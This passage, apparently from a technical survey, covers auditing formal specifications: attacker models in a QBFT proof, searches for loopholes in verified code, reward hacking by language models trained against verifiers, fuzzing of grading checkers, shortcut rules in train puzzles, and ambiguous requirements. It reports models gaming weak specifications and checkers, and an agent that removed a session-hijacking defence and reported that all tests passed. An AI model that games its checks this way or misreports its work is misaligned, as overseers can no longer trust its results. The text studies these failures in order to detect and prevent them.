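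A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment at least one way to meet its assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to use it. For example, if the obstacle has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right, the robot might block its way to the lower left while leaving the way to the upper right open. Some specifications also have no non-conflicting controller, and Majumdar and colleagues leave open what a tool should do in that case.

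### An attacker model with errors that cancelled out

In a security proof, the environment includes an attacker, and the attacker model is an assumption about what that attacker can do. Restricting the attacker makes the proof easier but its result weaker. Giving the attacker impossible powers makes the result stronger but the proof harder, and a correct system may then fail verification.

The verified version of QBFT, a consensus protocol from the Ethereum ecosystem, contained errors in both directions. QBFT lets a group of computers, or nodes, agree on each new block of transactions even if an attacker controls some of them. A node approves a block by signing it with a commit seal, and the block becomes final when it has seals from a large enough group of nodes, called a quorum. The attacker's nodes can do anything except break the cryptography, so they can copy a seal they have received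 but cannot forge an honest node's seal.

Goldweber and colleagues examined this model in their IronSpec study. The main definition of the attacker's behaviour has 48 lines, and the implementation and proof together have about 15,000. The proof established that honest nodes never disagree about the blockchain, provided the attacker does only what the model allows.

The proof still held for eleven mutants of the attacker model that made the attacker weaker, as expected, because a proof that works against a strong attacker also works against a weaker one. But some of these mutants left the attacker able to do almost nothing, or removed it altogether. This led Goldweber and colleagues to ask whether the original attacker was already too restricted.

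One model let the attacker extract seals only from certain types of message, so it wrongly ruled out a move that a real attacker could certainly make. In this move, the attacker receives a proposal for a block that carries a quorum of seals, copies the block and its seals into a message announcing a new block, and sends it. A small proof that the model allowed the move failed, while a proof that the model forbade it succeeded.

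Goldweber and colleagues then corrected the model so that the attacker could forward seals from any message, and the proof of the whole system failed. To check that the failure was genuine, they constructed a concrete run in which the corrected model violates the safety property, and the system's developers confirmed the violation.

The violation was possible because the model was also too permissive. It let the attacker send a proposal containing honest nodes' seals that the attacker had never received, which amounts to forging their signatures. A function that supplies new blocks had a related gap. It had a specification but no code, and the specification allowed a block that already carried a full quorum of seals, so even an honest node that called the function could send a proposal with seals that nobody had issued.

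In the original model, the attacker could not copy these impossible seals from a proposal into an announcement, where they could make a block final. This restriction hid the effects of the forgery, so the proof passed.

The violation depends on forged seals, so it is not evidence of a practical attack on QBFT. But the original proof did not cover an attacker who copies seals between messages, which requires no forgery. Correcting only the excessive powers would have strengthened the assumptions further, and the proof would presumably still have passed without covering that attacker.

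### The distributed validator

In a second case, several nodes use a protocol to act jointly as one Ethereum validator. The validator signs attestations, which are votes about the state of the blockchain, and Ethereum penalizes certain invalid combinations of votes. The proof was meant to show that the group never signs such a combination, even if an attacker controls some of its nodes.

IronSpec generated 110 mutants of the attacker's 23-line definition, and seven survived after a little over three hours of computation. Three revealed an unnecessary restriction on the messages the attacker could send, similar to the one in QBFT. Another three showed that the model did not define precisely enough which attestations the attacker could create. Goldweber and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which this vagueness could lead to a safety violation. The remaining mutant was a false alarm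 that concerned only attestations somebody had already created.

The search for the counterexample covered only behaviour that the original definition allowed and a surviving mutant forbade. This reduced the definition to a single condition, which was much easier to test than the whole definition.

### Testing an attacker in both directions

These cases suggest that an auditor should write two lists. The first covers what a real attacker can do, such as replaying an old message, copying a signed item into a new message, sending different messages to different nodes, or staying silent, and the auditor tries to prove that the model allows each action. The second covers what the attacker cannot do, such as using an honest node's signature without having received it, and the auditor tries to prove that the model forbids each action.

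As with other specification tests, a failed proof is conclusive only if the auditor can prove the opposite. Goldweber and colleagues took a few hours to several days to write a full set of these tests for each of the larger systems.

Mutation is more informative when it gives the attacker more powers, because a proof that holds against one attacker should also hold against a weaker one. If the proof still passes with a stronger attacker, the system is safer than its developers showed. If it fails, the auditor has to find out whether the new power is unrealistic, the system is vulnerable, or another part of the model is wrong. In QBFT, adding one realistic power was enough to expose the forged seals. This is also a reason to correct one error at a time and rerun the full proof after each correction.

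### Whether the assumptions are true

A well-separated specification can still rest on a false assumption. The test shows that the robot cannot force the door to stay shut, but the door's motor may fail anyway. Tests of an attacker model have a similar limit, because they compare the model with the auditor's idea of an attacker. An auditor who hasn't considered that an attacker might steal an honest node's signing key won't test for it.

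A statement may also be on the wrong side of the implication from assumptions to guarantees. One of Ma'ayan and Maoz's teams wrote rules for a robot's "freeze mode" as assumptions when they should have been guarantees. The specification remained realizable and well separated, so neither check revealed the mistake. All the teams found errors in specifications that had passed both checks.

Finding out whether an assumption holds requires observing the environment. Spectra's controllers print a warning when the environment violates an assumption, after which the guarantees may no longer hold. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, 2026) uses recorded violations to revise specifications. Its case studies, which include a lift and a mine pump, each pair a realizable specification with a run that deliberately breaks at least one assumption.

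Such recordings can refute a safety assumption, such as "the door never opens while the robot is in the doorway", but they cannot prove that it will always hold. A finite recording can neither prove nor refute a recurring assumption, such as "the door will always open again", because a door that has been shut for a year might still open tomorrow and keep reopening forever. To make the recurring assumption testable, the designer has to add a deadline, for example that the door opens at least once an hour whenever the doorway is clear.

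## Searching for the cheapest way to satisfy a specification

A mutation tool starts from a correct program and makes small changes. A loophole search can start anywhere, so it can reach programs that look nothing like the original. Its goal is to find a program p that meets two conditions:

1. For every input x, the pair (x, p(x)) lies in S, the set of behaviours the specification allows.
2. For at least one input x, the pair (x, p(x)) lies outside I, the set of intended behaviours.

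Auditors usually look for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, or the one that is easiest to find, because an optimizer is likely to produce that one. Theorem statements can have loopholes too. For example, an AI system proved a version of Erdős problem 124 that was easier than the intended one.

A verifier can check the first condition but not the second, so every search needs a stand-in for the intent.

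### Recognizing a wrong program

In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that exploit weak specifications, and they list seven for insertion sort. The table shows what each program returns for the input [0, −1, −2, −3, −4], and whether that output would be acceptable under two stand-ins for the intended behavior.

| Program | Output | Disagrees with a correct sort on this input? | Output changes if the input is reordered? |
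|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | [−4, −3, −2, −1, 0] | No | Yes |
| Return the list unchanged | [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the first element | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes |
| Return only the first element | [0] | Yes | Yes |
| Return all zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | Yes | No |
| Count up from zero | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] | Yes | No |
| Return the empty list | [ ] | Yes | No |

Comparison with a reference program exposes six of the seven faulty programs. It misses the one that reverses its input, because this input happens to be in descending order. Reordering the input exposes that program, since a correct sort gives the same output for any order, but it misses three others whose output is wrong but doesn't depend on the order. Unlike comparison, reordering doesn't require a reference program.

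All seven programs are also suspiciously short. Length is easy to check but unreliable as a warning sign, because some tasks have short solutions and some cheats are long. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests as their stand-in. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, with visible tests of each feature. The hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size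 of the reference program.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failures, such as when an agent tries to build a working database and gets the interactions between features wrong. The distinction matters little to an auditor, because in both cases the program passed the visible tests without doing what the customer wanted.

### Asking for a wrong program

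The simplest search tries a fixed list of trivial programs: return zero, return an empty list, return the input, or call any function that the specification mentions. DafnyCert's most productive mutation was of this kind. A language model can go further by reading the specification and looking for what it leaves out. Bai and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Several models write specifications for a task.
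2. A stronger model writes programs that should satisfy these specifications but do the wrong thing.
3. The tool runs the programs on valid inputs.
4. It keeps each output that differs from the reference program's output but that the specification accepts.

The outputs then serve as tests for other specifications. Bai and colleagues applied this to VERINA, the Lean benchmark mentioned earlier, and raised the average number of wrong outputs per problem from about 13 to 1,114. The share of GPT-5.5's specifications that passed fell from 69% to 44%. The expansion cost $58.89 in model fees.

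Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, measured how often such a search succeeds when a gap certainly exists. He took 12 programming tasks with specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and weakened a postcondition in each. Models then had three attempts to write a program that exploits the gap. A program counted only if it passed four tests:

1. It verifies against the weakened specification.
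2. It fails verification once the missing condition is back.
3. It compiles and runs.
4. It gives a wrong answer on at least one official test case.

The last test is necessary because a failed proof alone is ambiguous.

With three independent attempts, the models succeeded in 85 of 144 trials (59%). When they received the results of compilation, verification and testing after each attempt, they succeeded in only 39 (27%). The prompt still asked for a wrong program, but the feedback seems to have led the models to correct their mistakes. In a control experiment, the models saw their previous attempt with blank feedback and succeeded in 71 trials, so most of the drop came from the content of the feedback. Agrawal did not find this effect in Dafny or Lean, so it may be specific to this set-up.

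The wrong programs also helped repair the specifications. Given only the weakened specifications, the task descriptions and some test cases, a model wrote successful programs in 14 of 48 attempts. That number rose to 39 after a model strengthened the specifications using the wrong programs from a fresh run of independent attempts. With the original, complete specifications, it was 44.

### Training a model and reading what it learns

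Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. If a verifier provides the score, training becomes an extensive search for programs the verifier accepts, even if no one intended it as an audit.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks and evaluated it on 265 others. Each task gave a description in English, a formal specification and an empty function to fill in. A program earned 1 point if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if it changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof.

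The average score on the evaluation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. A program that doesn't verify earns at most 0.1, so at least 53% of the programs verified. But the model's additions to the code had become very short, and its programs barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. Tan read the programs the system had logged for five evaluation tasks and found two main ways of exploiting the specifications.

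In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another task, the specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The task included this function with its formula, a·b − a − b + 1, so the model called it.

These are different problems, because only returning 0 is wrong for the customer. Calling the helper gives the right area, so the program's behaviour lies within I as defined above. But it defeats the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to write algorithms. The auditor can count it as a loophole only if the intent includes how the program gets its answer.

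Tan then had another language model rate the tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description and how much of the answer they gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On these, training with up to four attempts per task raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the filter also removed easy tasks, comparing this result with the earlier score doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from loopholes. The five logged tasks don't show this either.

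The system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards more thoroughly against tampering. It extracts the specification from each submission, requires it to match the original exactly, and looks for assumptions that replace a proof. A program that verifies only because it altered the specification scores below any honest attempt. However, a program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing would still earn full marks, because it leaves the specification unchanged and adds no assumptions. Ma and colleagues had one check from outside the specification. When their agent also had to fix real software projects, the share of fixes that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, so at least some of the improvement was genuine.

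### Fuzzing the checker before training

Tan's first training run used about 200,000 verifier calls before anyone looked for loopholes. Looking for them before training takes less compute. *SpecGuard* (2026) aims to prove that a task is broken before an agent can cheat on it, and Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, attacks the scoring program.

Such a checker may have to find the answer in a long response, convert it to a number and compare it with the right one. Each step can go wrong even if the task itself is clear. Ray calls a response c a silent false positive if the checker accepts it but it is wrong, or A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. His method has five steps:

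1. Write sample tasks with known answers.
2. Generate faulty responses by category, such as contradictory answers, missing fields, or code that only prints the expected text.
3. Run each response through the checker and through a stricter version of it.
4. Record both verdicts.
5. Examine the responses that only the original accepts, add a check that excludes them, and repeat with new variations.

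Ray tried this on three checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs.

| What the checker judges | Deliberate bug | Wrong responses accepted | Most effective repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | Takes the first number it finds | 83% | Require a marked final answer |
| Requests to other software | Checks only that the required fields exist | 87% | Check the values in the fields |
| Short programs | Runs only visible tests and accepts printed text | 56% | Ignore printed text and add hidden tests |

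The strict versions accepted none of the wrong responses. A random search over ready-made response templates found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for software requests. This might be expected when a checker accepts more than four in five wrong responses. A simple learning algorithm earned an average reward of 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers.

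Since Ray planted the bugs and wrote the strict checkers himself, these rates are not estimates for checkers in actual use. He also tested three existing checkers. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. Whether that is a fault depends on what the task requires. The tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty requests, but it couldn't parse any of them, so, like a vacuous proof, the perfect result doesn't show that the tool can detect the faults.

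### Renaming the objects

A checker for reasoning puzzles can award points to a model that finds no pattern. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains. The model is told, for example, that train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. It must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". But the answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" also gives every train the right direction, so a checker that tests only the directions accepts it.

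Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, catches this by changing the names:

1. Check the model's rule on the original puzzle.
2. Rename every train and car, but keep colours and all other attributes.
3. Check the same rule on the renamed puzzle.
4. Report a shortcut if the rule passes only on the original.

The red-car rule passes both checks, while the list of directions fails the second because train0 no longer exists. The method also catches disguised lists. GPT-5 once wrote a rule that a train goes east if it has any car on a list of individual cars.

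Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models not trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers took none. Two of the three Olmo models that were trained this way also took none, so such training doesn't always produce shortcuts.

A controlled experiment is better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. One run used the original checker, and the other used a checker that renamed the objects. With the original checker, the model's score began to diverge from its score on renamed puzzles about halfway through training, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment covered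 only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a similar tendency outside logic puzzles. In settings such as sales, data entry and coding, they compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its instructions more often, with increases of 32% to 170%.

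Renaming can't expose a rule that uses only attributes but fits the puzzle by coincidence, such as "trains with three cars go east."

### Malicious logic where the specification is silent

A person can exploit gaps too. Chip designers often leave a circuit's behaviour open when it doesn't matter, such as an output's value while nothing is reading it. Fern (2017) explains that this freedom helps design tools make the circuit smaller or faster, but also lets an attacker choose those values without violating the specification. Malicious logic usually hides by staying inactive until a rare trigger that tests are unlikely to produce, but *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing* (Fern and Cheng, 2015) points out that logic that changes only unspecified behaviour doesn't need such a trigger.

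*Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* (Fern and Cheng, 2019) gives an example involving a standard connection between parts of a chip, for which the chip designer ARM supplies 48 formal checks. Fern and Cheng added logic that let two components covertly pass data to each other through unused storage, and none of the checks failed.

Their search for such gaps has three steps:

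1. Record simulations of the circuit and note when no check applies to a given signal.
2. Summarize those moments as conditions, such as "while the circuit is resetting".
3. Ask a solver whether the signal can still affect the circuit's outputs under each condition. If it can, report the condition.

In the version without malicious logic, the search found 31 unchecked conditions and cleared 27 of them automatically. Two of the remaining four revealed a place where an attacker could leak data during a reset, and the other two were false alarms. With the malicious logic in place, the search also reported the conditions that logic used. In a separate memory circuit, the search found an accidental bug in which reading and writing an empty memory at the same time returned random data.

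The covert channel also shows a limit of comparing S with I one behaviour at a time. If nobody is reading an output, any single value on it is harmless, but a value that always matches a secret key is harmful, and the match can be detected only by comparing runs with different keys. Step 3 makes a similar comparison when it checks whether two different values of a signal lead to different outputs.

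### A theorem about imperfect objectives

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a substitute for what one really wants. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the substitute, or proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

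J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

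The proxy becomes hackable if policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem generalizes this. If a set of policies includes every small adjustment to the action probabilities of some policy, then two rewards can be unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because both reward totals are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions rank points differently, one rises and the other falls in some direction, and a small adjustment to the policy can move in that direction. The result still holds if the set is restricted to nearly optimal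 or nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist, provided the policies don't all behave alike.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also concerns only whether hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice, and describe their definition as arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes an alternative definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than some reference policy.

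Not every logical specification has a loophole. Suppose a program scores 1 if it meets the specification and 0 otherwise, and its true value is 1 if it meets the intent and 0 otherwise. For individual programs, the specification is then hackable under the definition only if the verifier accepts some wrong program and rejects some right one. The weak sorting specification accepts every correct sort, so it counts as unhackable, even though a program that returns the empty list also scores 1.

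By this definition, a specification can also be hackable without having a loophole. The theorem implies this when a specification accepts only some of the correct programs and no wrong ones, and a model chooses among programs at random. A model that always writes a correct but rejected program then scores lower than one that writes an accepted program half the time and fails otherwise, even though the first model is correct more often. A proof about one finished program only requires that S lie inside I, which the theorem does not rule out.

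The theorem is more relevant to training. A model that samples programs for a task is a random policy, so its average score can rise while its share of correct programs falls, unless the specification accepts exactly the programs that meet the intent. With the weak sorting specification, a model that sorts correctly 90% of the time and otherwise crashes scores 0.9, while one that always returns the empty list scores 1.

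### When the search finds nothing

Anyone can recheck a loophole once a search has found it. If the search finds none, the specification may be sound or the search may be weak. Every task in Agrawal's experiment had a gap, so the miss rates give a rough idea of how weak a search can be. Three independent attempts missed the gap 41% of the time, and three attempts with feedback missed it 73%.

Suppose an auditor initially gives a gap the probability g, and the search finds an existing gap with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a gap becomes

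g(1 − d) / (g(1 − d) + 1 − g)

If g starts at 50%, an unsuccessful search with independent attempts (d = 0.59) lowers it to 29%, and one with feedback (d = 0.27) lowers it only to 42%. Either result is some evidence, but neither would justify much confidence.

Repeating the search with different models helps considerably. Each of Agrawal's 12 gaps was found in at least two of the 12 trials with independent attempts, so the four models together missed none. Real gaps are probably harder to find, because these models knew that a gap existed and saw examples of wrong programs, and seven of the tasks had lost their entire condition on the output. An auditor can estimate d for a specification by removing some of its clauses and counting how many of the resulting gaps the search finds, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted gaps resemble real ones.

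The search should also be at least as capable as whatever will later optimize against the specification. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, so an audit at that setting would have missed the shortcuts it took at higher reasoning effort.

A proof can sometimes replace the search. If DafnyCert, or the similar check in *SpecAgent* (2026), proves that a specification allows only one output for each input, no search can find another. Someone still has to check that this output is the intended one.

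## Requirements that can be read in two ways

An invented staff handbook contains this rule:

> Employees who work full-time or have a permanent contract  
> and have completed 12 months of service may take parental leave.

The 12 months may apply to everyone, or only to people who qualify through a permanent contract. Write F for "works full-time", P for "has a permanent contract" and T for "has completed 12 months", and assume that nobody else may take leave. The two readings are then

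Strict: eligible ↔ (F ∨ P) ∧ T

Generous: eligible ↔ F ∨ (P ∧ T)

A programmer can prove a leave system correct under either formula. An employer who wants to save money has a reason to choose the strict one, and an AI agent may choose whichever is easier to prove. The ambiguity becomes a loophole because whoever makes the choice can cite the text and a valid proof, even if the handbook's author meant the opposite. Mutation checks would not expose the problem, because the program and its specification are based on the same reading.

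### Finding a case that separates the readings

A solver can compare the two formulas by looking for an employee whom they treat differently. Nobody is eligible under the strict formula but not the generous one, because anyone who satisfies (F ∨ P) ∧ T satisfies either F or P ∧ T. But the solver finds that someone with F true and T false, such as a full-time employee who joined three months ago, is eligible only under the generous formula. This employee is a distinguishing input, and the handbook's author doesn't need to read any logic to say whether she should get leave.

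The general method has four steps:

1. Have two or more people or models formalize the requirement independently, using the same names for the same quantities.
2. Ask a solver for an input that satisfies one formula and violates the other, in both directions.
3. If there is one, turn it into a concrete case.
4. Ask the person responsible which outcome they meant, and rewrite the requirement to match.

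In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) automated most of the search for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements of a dialysis machine. A language model formalized each requirement five times, and a solver compared every pair of results. Twelve requirements (19%) had formalizations that differed in meaning. For example, the document sets one air-detection threshold for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the formalizations differed at exactly 200. Random tests would rarely hit that value, but a solver finds it directly.

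For the last step, their tool instead has a model rewrite each ambiguous requirement until all five formalizations agree, and the user reviews the new text afterwards. All 12 requirements converged, but this only shows that the new wording is clear. The model may have chosen the wrong reading, and a user who sees one clear sentence can easily miss that the original could be read in more than one way.

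Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that clarifies ambiguous requests by generating several candidate programs and asking the user about inputs on which they differ. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" wants each shared element only once. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without the tool and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the gain may differ in large projects.

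*ClarifySTL* (2026) also puts questions to the user but doesn't use a solver to find them. It translates several candidate formulas back into English, and a language model looks for differences between the descriptions. This suits users who can't read temporal logic, but the model could miss a difference in meaning or report one that is only in the wording.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. Several models translate each statement into logic, and if too few agree, the service returns up to two competing interpretations with scenarios that show how they differ. The company sets the required level of agreement. Lowering it leads to fewer warnings about ambiguity but more wrong translations.

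### When there are many readings and nobody to ask

A requirement can have more than two readings. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, discuss the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A model might formalize it in four ways:

- Every request carries valid credentials of some kind.
- Every request uses mutual TLS, in which both computers prove their identity with certificates.
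- Every request uses mutual TLS and carries a signed token.
- Every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.

Their method sorts such candidates by strength and then searches from both ends. One search looks for the weakest candidates that are enough to satisfy the rule, and the other for the strongest candidates that the rule makes necessary. Call the combined results "enough" and "necessary". The cases that remain unsettled satisfy

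necessary ∧ ¬enough

together with whatever is known about the context. Acar and Goldweber call this formula the ambiguity residue. If no case can satisfy it, the context has settled the meaning.

Suppose the context requires two independent layers of authentication. In this example, a model judges that mutual TLS with either a token or an approved address is enough, and that mutual TLS is necessary. The residue then contains systems that use mutual TLS throughout but don't consistently use either tokens or approved addresses. The precise question for the rule's author is whether some other second layer would be enough. The judgement that mutual TLS is necessary is also debatable, because a token and an approved address would make two layers without it.

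If there is nobody to ask, the safe choice depends on how the formula will be used. A guarantee that a tool enforces should be at least as strict as the intent, so that S lies inside I. An assumption that somebody else relies on should be no stricter than the intent. Choosing a formula by majority vote ensures neither. In 20 expert-reviewed cases, majority vote chose an unsafe formula in 25%, while the two-sided search chose none. Among 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe results from the search, but they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged, so there may be more.

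### Descriptions and tests that contradict each other

A coding task usually states its requirements twice, once in a description and once in tests. If the two conflict, an agent can follow the version that earns it a passing grade. In an example from *SpecGuard*, the description asked an agent to preserve a defence against attackers who hijack a user's session. When a test was altered to conflict with that requirement, the agent removed the defence and reported that all the tests passed.

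The tool looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the specification and compares the output with what the test demands.
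4. Lean checks whether at least one comparison fails. If so, any program that agrees with the specification must fail that test, so no program can satisfy both.

In one task, the web framework Django must print years with four digits. The specification pads with zeros, so year 1 becomes "0001". Someone changed the test to expect "001", and Lean confirms that the two differ.

If the tool finds a conflict but can't produce a complete proof, it can still report the conflict based on evidence from running the specification. It can also return "inconclusive", for example when the connector can't express a test in the specification's terms.

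The main experiment used 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a collection based on real Python projects. In each task, a test had been altered to contradict the task's description. The original tasks were used to measure false alarms. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also acted as a judge, reading each task and giving a verdict five times, with the majority verdict counted.

| Method and model | Detected | Of all tasks, certified by Lean | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
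|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

The best detection rate and the best certification rate come from different models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than *SpecGuard* and raised fewer false alarms. *SpecGuard* missed far fewer conflicts because it returned "inconclusive" for about a third of the tasks, while the judge always gave a definite answer. Stopping the inconclusive tasks along with those flagged as conflicts would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but it would hold back about 24% of the sound tasks.

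False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. If one task in 20 contained a conflict, only about a third of the tool's alarms with GPT-5.6 Sol would be real, compared with nearly 60% of the judge's. The advantage of a certificate is that a person can inspect the specification, the translated test and the connector instead of trusting a verdict.

Such inspection is necessary because Lean doesn't check whether the translations are faithful. An expert examined 60 certificates for correctly detected conflicts, 15 from each model, and classified 52 as faithful, two as weak and six as spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful. One certificate concerned a test that had been changed to require an error message when a program saves a figure. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector simply declared that the test failed. The theorem would have held whatever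 the test required, so it is another vacuous guarantee.

Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking. When the tool received both the original and altered tests, detection with GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 73.9% and certification to 67.0%. An auditor could often supply both versions of a changed test, because version histories usually preserve the old one.

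In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test changed the result of a multiplication. "Inconclusive" is the right answer in such cases, but the tool with GPT-5.6 Sol certified conflicts in 32% of its runs on these tasks. These conflicts are scored as successes because the tests were wrong, but the expected behaviour in the specifications must have come from the code or general knowledge rather than the stated intent.

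The design also hides ambiguity in the description. The specification is a program with one output per input, so the agent that writes it has to pick one reading of the description. If the task is to "remove duplicates" and the specification keeps one copy of each number, Lean would certify that the specification conflicts with a test that expects [1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. But a program that removes every number that appears more than once would satisfy both the test and the other reading of the description.

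The researchers also collected 22 conflicts from GitHub issues and proposed changes dated 2026. The tool reported nine of them (eight with certificates), wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on twelve. People had confirmed that all 22 were genuine, so this trial doesn't measure false alarms.

### Two agents reading the same eligibility rules

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) measured how often two agents formalize the same text the same way, using eligibility rules from 96 clinical trials. One agent extracted the numerical conditions and turned them into a Dafny specification. The other extracted them separately and wrote a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. This second agent received the names and types of the specification's variables, but not its thresholds. Dafny then tried to prove that the program and the specification always agree.

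An earlier version of the experiment shows why the separation matters. Both agents received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, which left them little to disagree about, and 50 of 52 proofs succeeded at the first attempt. Agreement was much lower when each agent read the text for itself.

| Specification by | Program by | Agreed | One agent missed conditions | Contradicted each other |
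|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages exclude failed extractions and programs with basic errors. Maji checked the 144 agreements in two ways, which cast doubt on only two of them. A search for gaming found one program that called the specification and returned its answer. Removing this case lowered agreement in the third row from 14.3% to 13.2%. Mutation checks also flagged this case, along with a specification that no patient could satisfy. Maji reported the second case separately, but removing it too would lower the second row from 53.0% to 51.8%. The search for gaming looked only for direct calls to the specification, so it could have missed a less obvious shortcut.

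Agreement fell quickly as the rules became longer. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the agents agreed on 79% of documents with one to three conditions, 53% of those with four to seven, and two of the 13 with eight or more. The first two figures are roughly consistent with the agents agreeing on each condition about nine times in ten.

Agents can disagree even when a text is unambiguous. In one trial, they wrote "age > 18" and "age ≥ 18", so a patient aged exactly 18 is a useful case to ask about. In another, they wrote "age ≥ 18" and "age < 18", and at least one of them had probably mishandled an exclusion rule. The agents also had different instructions, one to read literally and the other to infer the clinical intent. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the texts were ambiguous, and because it had no reference answers, it can't show which agent was right.

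### Why two formalizations can share a mistake

Agreement is good evidence only if the two readers were likely to make different mistakes, and copies of the same model often make the same ones. Suppose a model chooses the more common of two readings 95% of the time. Five independent samples will then all agree with probability 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵, or about 77%, so comparing five formalizations would usually miss the ambiguity. The person who wrote the requirement may have meant the rarer reading. Acar and Goldweber warn that their system uses one model to write the candidates, judge them and audit the results, so a single misreading can affect every stage.

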